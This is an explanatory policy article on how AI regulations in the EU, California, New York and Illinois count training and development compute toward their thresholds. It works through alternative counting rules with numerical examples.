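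AI companies now also use their finished models to help build new ones. A researcher might ask a coding agent to speed up the software that prepares training data. The agent reads the code, writes a change, runs tests and tries again if they fail. It calls a finished model at each step, so the company's chips run inference, but no customer receives the output and no model's parameters change.

This computing counts as development compute, like other inference used in development. But it isn't part of any training run, and often isn't tied to a particular model, since faster data software may help every model the company trains afterwards. Any experiment the agent launches uses additional compute.

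Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how developers allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs.

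One week is a small sample, and "AI-driven" work could include experiments that agents launched as well as the compute that ran the agents. The figure still roughly shows how agents can change the final-run share. Suppose a company uses 10 percent of its development compute for final runs, then adds coding agents that account for 12 percent of the new, larger total. Its final-run share falls to 8.8 percent, even though its training runs and experiments have not changed.

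## Choosing what a compute threshold should count

A compute threshold needs a number and a rule about which computing to count. Epoch's estimates are relevant to the rule because most of a developer's computing may go uncounted. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all apply their thresholds to the training of a single model, and none of them clearly counts experiments.

### What the laws count now

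The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the model's risks unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. An explanatory passage in the Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the total.

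Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes evaluations and the training of teacher models, whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. It also excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data.

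The guidelines have no specific rule for failed training runs. By their logic, a failed run counts only if the developer reuses its parameters in the new model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

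The three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". New York adopted the same wording when it amended its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois adopted it in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the definition. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

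| Use of compute | EU, under the guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data generation | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Probably count only if the model reuses their parameters | Not mentioned |
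| Evaluations | Do not count | Not mentioned |

The state laws list what the count "shall include", so it could include other items too. But the natural reading is that the laws cover only the training of the model itself. The count would then exclude experiments and teacher models, because they involve training other models. Synthetic data is less clear, since a court could treat generating it either as part of training or as preparation for it.

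Epoch leaves unreleased models out of final training runs, and the legal counts also differ from Epoch's here. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, whether or not it releases the model. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

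### From spending to FLOP

Comparing Epoch's shares of spending with a legal threshold requires an adjustment for utilisation. Let s be the final-run share of spending, and let u be the utilisation of all other development work as a fraction of the final run's utilisation. If a company pays the same price for the same chips throughout, a dollar buys the same chip time in either case, but a dollar of other work yields only u times as many operations. The final run's share of development FLOP is therefore:

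FLOP share = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × u)

With s at 0.10 and u at 0.5, this gives the 18 percent mentioned earlier. The 0.5 is an assumption, because Denain and Wu do not estimate how much less fully experiments use chips than the final run does. If the final run were mostly reinforcement learning, which also uses chips poorly, u could be above 1.

A hypothetical model with a final run of 5×10^25 FLOP would have a development total of 2.75×10^26 FLOP if that run was 18 percent of the compute behind the model. It would therefore cross the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if development compute counted. This result depends little on the assumed utilisation, u. If the final run's share of spending is 10 percent, the development total is 1 + 9u times the final run, so it exceeds 10^26 FLOP whenever u is above about 0.11.

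The next table gives the same model's total development compute at the final-run share Epoch estimated for each of the three companies.

| Final-run share of spending | u = 0.25 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (OpenAI) | 1.6×10^26 | 2.75×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 1.4×10^26 | 2.3×10^26 | 4.1×10^26 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 9.3×10^25 | 1.4×10^26 | 2.2×10^26 |

The total passes 10^26 in eight of the nine cases but varies more than fivefold. The EU allows developers an error of 30 percent in their estimates, so a company-wide share is far too imprecise to decide whether a particular model is covered.

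### Counting only the final run

The narrowest rule is simple and measures the compute that directly produced the model. The state laws come closest to it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler consider training compute currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Their argument is also compatible with counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

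Before the final run starts, a developer can estimate its compute from the planned number of chips and days, or from the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens. Outsiders can check the estimate if the developer publishes those inputs.

Training compute is still a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks even though its final training run very likely used less compute. As developers learn to get more from each operation, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Counting more kinds of compute does not solve this problem, because developers can also find ways to use less compute on experiments.

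The narrow rule also lets developers avoid the threshold by moving work out of the final run. For example, a developer could generate better synthetic data and then train on it for less time. If the training took 9×10^25 FLOP and generating the data took a quarter as much, roughly the proportion for phi-4, the total would be about 1.1×10^26, but a rule that counted only the final run would leave the model below the American threshold. Such a rule would cover no additional developers in the three states if courts read the laws in the natural way, and in Europe it would be looser than the present rule.

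### Counting everything that feeds into the model

The Commission's rule removes most of the advantage of moving work into data generation, because private synthetic data counts wherever the developer produces it. If the American states adopted this rule, they would mainly cover additional models just below their 10^26 FLOP threshold. Even a model with as much synthetic data as phi-4 would need a training run of at least 8×10^25 FLOP to reach it.

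This requires more record-keeping. A developer has to log the compute for data it threw away, and it may use one synthetic dataset for several models or mix only part of it into the final training data. The 30 percent margin makes this easier, but it also makes the threshold less exact. A developer could honestly estimate a model's compute at 8×10^24 FLOP when the model actually used 1.04×10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

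Developers still have two ways around the rule. They could publish their synthetic data, since the Commission exempts data that anyone can obtain, but competitors could then use it too. They could also train a very large teacher model for internal use and release only a smaller model that learned from it. The compute used to generate private training data with the teacher counts toward the smaller model, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. This settles, for EU law, a question that Epoch AI left open in its article on GPT-5.

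The exclusion makes sense as a rule about the smaller model. If the teacher's training counted in full, one large teacher would put every model distilled from it over the threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone. California's law addresses the teacher more directly, because a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if the company never releases it.

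The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That rule depended on where a model's abilities came from, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher model's compute to add to the smaller model's total. The amended act does not contain the rule.

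### Counting all the compute behind a model

A third rule would add experiments, failed runs and other research to the model's total. None of the four laws does this, and Denain and Wu do not recommend it or any other legal definition.

The best reason to count experiments is that they are a sign of the developer's capability. A company that has tested thousands of ideas can get more from each operation in the final run, so its model may be far more capable than another model trained with the same compute. Counting experiments would also remove any incentive for developers to relabel part of a training run as research.

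The main reply is that experiments do not make a given model more dangerous. Two identical models pose the same risks, even if one team needed a hundred failed runs and the other took the method from a published paper. The Commission excludes lessons learnt by humans, which is consistent with this reply.

For duties that concern a particular model, such as testing it before release, the reply is more convincing. Heavy experimentation can mean that a developer is skilled, but it can also mean that the approach was new or the team was inefficient. Developing Kyutai's speech model took about 40 times the compute of its final training run because its design was unusual, not because it was especially powerful. A company that distilled a leading model might come close to matching it with few experiments, yet counting all development compute would make its model look less risky. That count would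 also include safety tests, which would give a developer near the threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

The argument from capability is stronger for duties that concern the whole company. California, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. A company's research effort is relevant to this duty because it affects how soon the company will have more powerful models to use internally.

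This rule would newly cover models like the hypothetical one above, with moderate final runs and a lot of research behind them. Many would come from leading companies that the law already covers because of a larger model. But a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP could also become a frontier developer, because the compute used in its experiments would count toward the threshold.

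Measuring total development compute would require complete internal logs and a rule for dividing shared research compute among models. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP on experiments that help it build five models, each with a final run of 2×10^25 FLOP. Whether any of these models crosses the American threshold depends on how the company allocates the experiments' compute among them.

| How to allocate the shared experiments | First model | Each of the other four | Models above 10^26 |
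|---|---|---|---|
| Divide them equally | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 | None |
| Charge them all to the first model | 1.2×10^26 | 2×10^25 | One |
| Charge them in full to every model | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | Five |

All three methods are defensible. Equal division counts each operation once, but it makes every model's total depend on how many others the company builds, so a company could stay under the threshold by releasing more small models. Assigning the experiments in full to every model reflects that each one benefited from all of them, but it counts the same computing five times. Assigning them to the first model treats the later ones as if they needed no research.

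A company-wide ratio such as Epoch's does not avoid the problem, because multiplying each final run by the same factor assumes that research divides among models in proportion to the size of their final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, that would assign about four-fifths of the residual to GPT-4.5, matching its share of final-run spending. Some of that research probably went into the reasoning models, which had much cheaper final runs, and some may not have contributed to any released model.

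A law would also need a starting date for the count. A new model may use some methods that the company developed several years earlier for a different product. Without a fixed period, developers could argue that almost any experiment belonged to an earlier model, to a future one or to general research.

### Counting the company's yearly total

Applying the threshold to a company's total development compute for the year avoids having to divide research compute among models. It also covers large research programmes that have not yet produced a model above the threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued more broadly for regulating companies instead of individual models.

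New York's original act set one threshold for the model and another for the company. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $100 million counted only the cost of training frontier models, so it was much narrower than development compute. The amended act replaced both tests with annual revenue above $500 million, which California and Illinois also use to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that in Illinois those duties include an annual independent audit, which no other state requires.

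Revenue is easy to verify, but it does not measure development. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train very large models and still have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer, whereas a rule based on development compute would cover it.

Whether a rule counts only final runs or all development compute also matters when the rule applies to companies. Suppose a law covered any company that spent more than $100 million a year on AI computing. On Epoch's figures, MiniMax and Z.ai would both be covered if the law counted all development compute, but neither would come close to the threshold if it counted only final runs.

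One advantage of a spending rule is that auditors already check company accounts. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai show that a law would need to specify when a cost counts, how to separate development costs from the cost of serving customers, and how to treat chips that the company owns. It would also need to add together the spending of affiliated companies, as the state laws do for revenue. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries.

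The amount of computing a dollar limit allows also depends on chip prices. If rental prices halve, a company can do twice as much computing before reaching the limit. A yearly limit in FLOP avoids this, but the company would have to measure every experiment, including small or interrupted jobs whose utilisation nobody normally records.

A company rule could miss a developer that spends little on research but trains one powerful model. A final run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million at the prices and utilisation used earlier. If final runs made up the same share of the developer's compute spending as they did of MiniMax's, it would spend about $700 million on development compute that year. A spending limit of $1 billion would exclude it, even though its model reached the American threshold. Unless the limit were much lower, a company rule would work better alongside a threshold for individual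 models than as a replacement for one.

### Changing the number with the count

If lawmakers count all development compute instead of only the final training run but keep the same threshold, the rule becomes stricter. When development compute is 5.5 times the final run, as in the hypothetical case, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on development compute has the same effect as a threshold of about 1.8×10^25 FLOP on the final run. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become equivalent to about 1.8×10^24 FLOP on the final run.

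In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Counting the compute used for experiments without raising the threshold would bring in still more models.

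Converting a limit of 10^26 on final runs to 5.5×10^26 on development compute would keep the coverage the same only for developers whose development compute is 5.5 times their final runs. If u is 0.5, a company with MiniMax's final-run share has a ratio of about 2.7, so its final run could reach 2×10^26 before the new rule applied. A company with a ratio of 10 would be covered once its final run reached 5.5×10^25. The new rule would be looser for companies that copy and stricter for companies that explore, regardless of what their models can do.

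Regulators could choose the factor more carefully if they first collected development totals from several companies. They could also keep the model threshold and add a separate, higher one for a company's yearly development compute. Lawmakers could then attach testing duties to the model and internal research duties to the company, without deciding which experiments belong to which model.

The EU can change its compute threshold fairly easily, because the European Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, and it has left open changing the list of excluded computing as technology develops.

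In California, the decision stays with the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York and Illinois also provide for annual reports that may recommend changes, starting in 2028 and 2029.

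California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of all the compute behind one model would be complicated and hard to verify, because it depends on private logs and on how the company allocates shared research. Yearly spending is easier to verify, but a company may not know until late in the year whether it will exceed the threshold.
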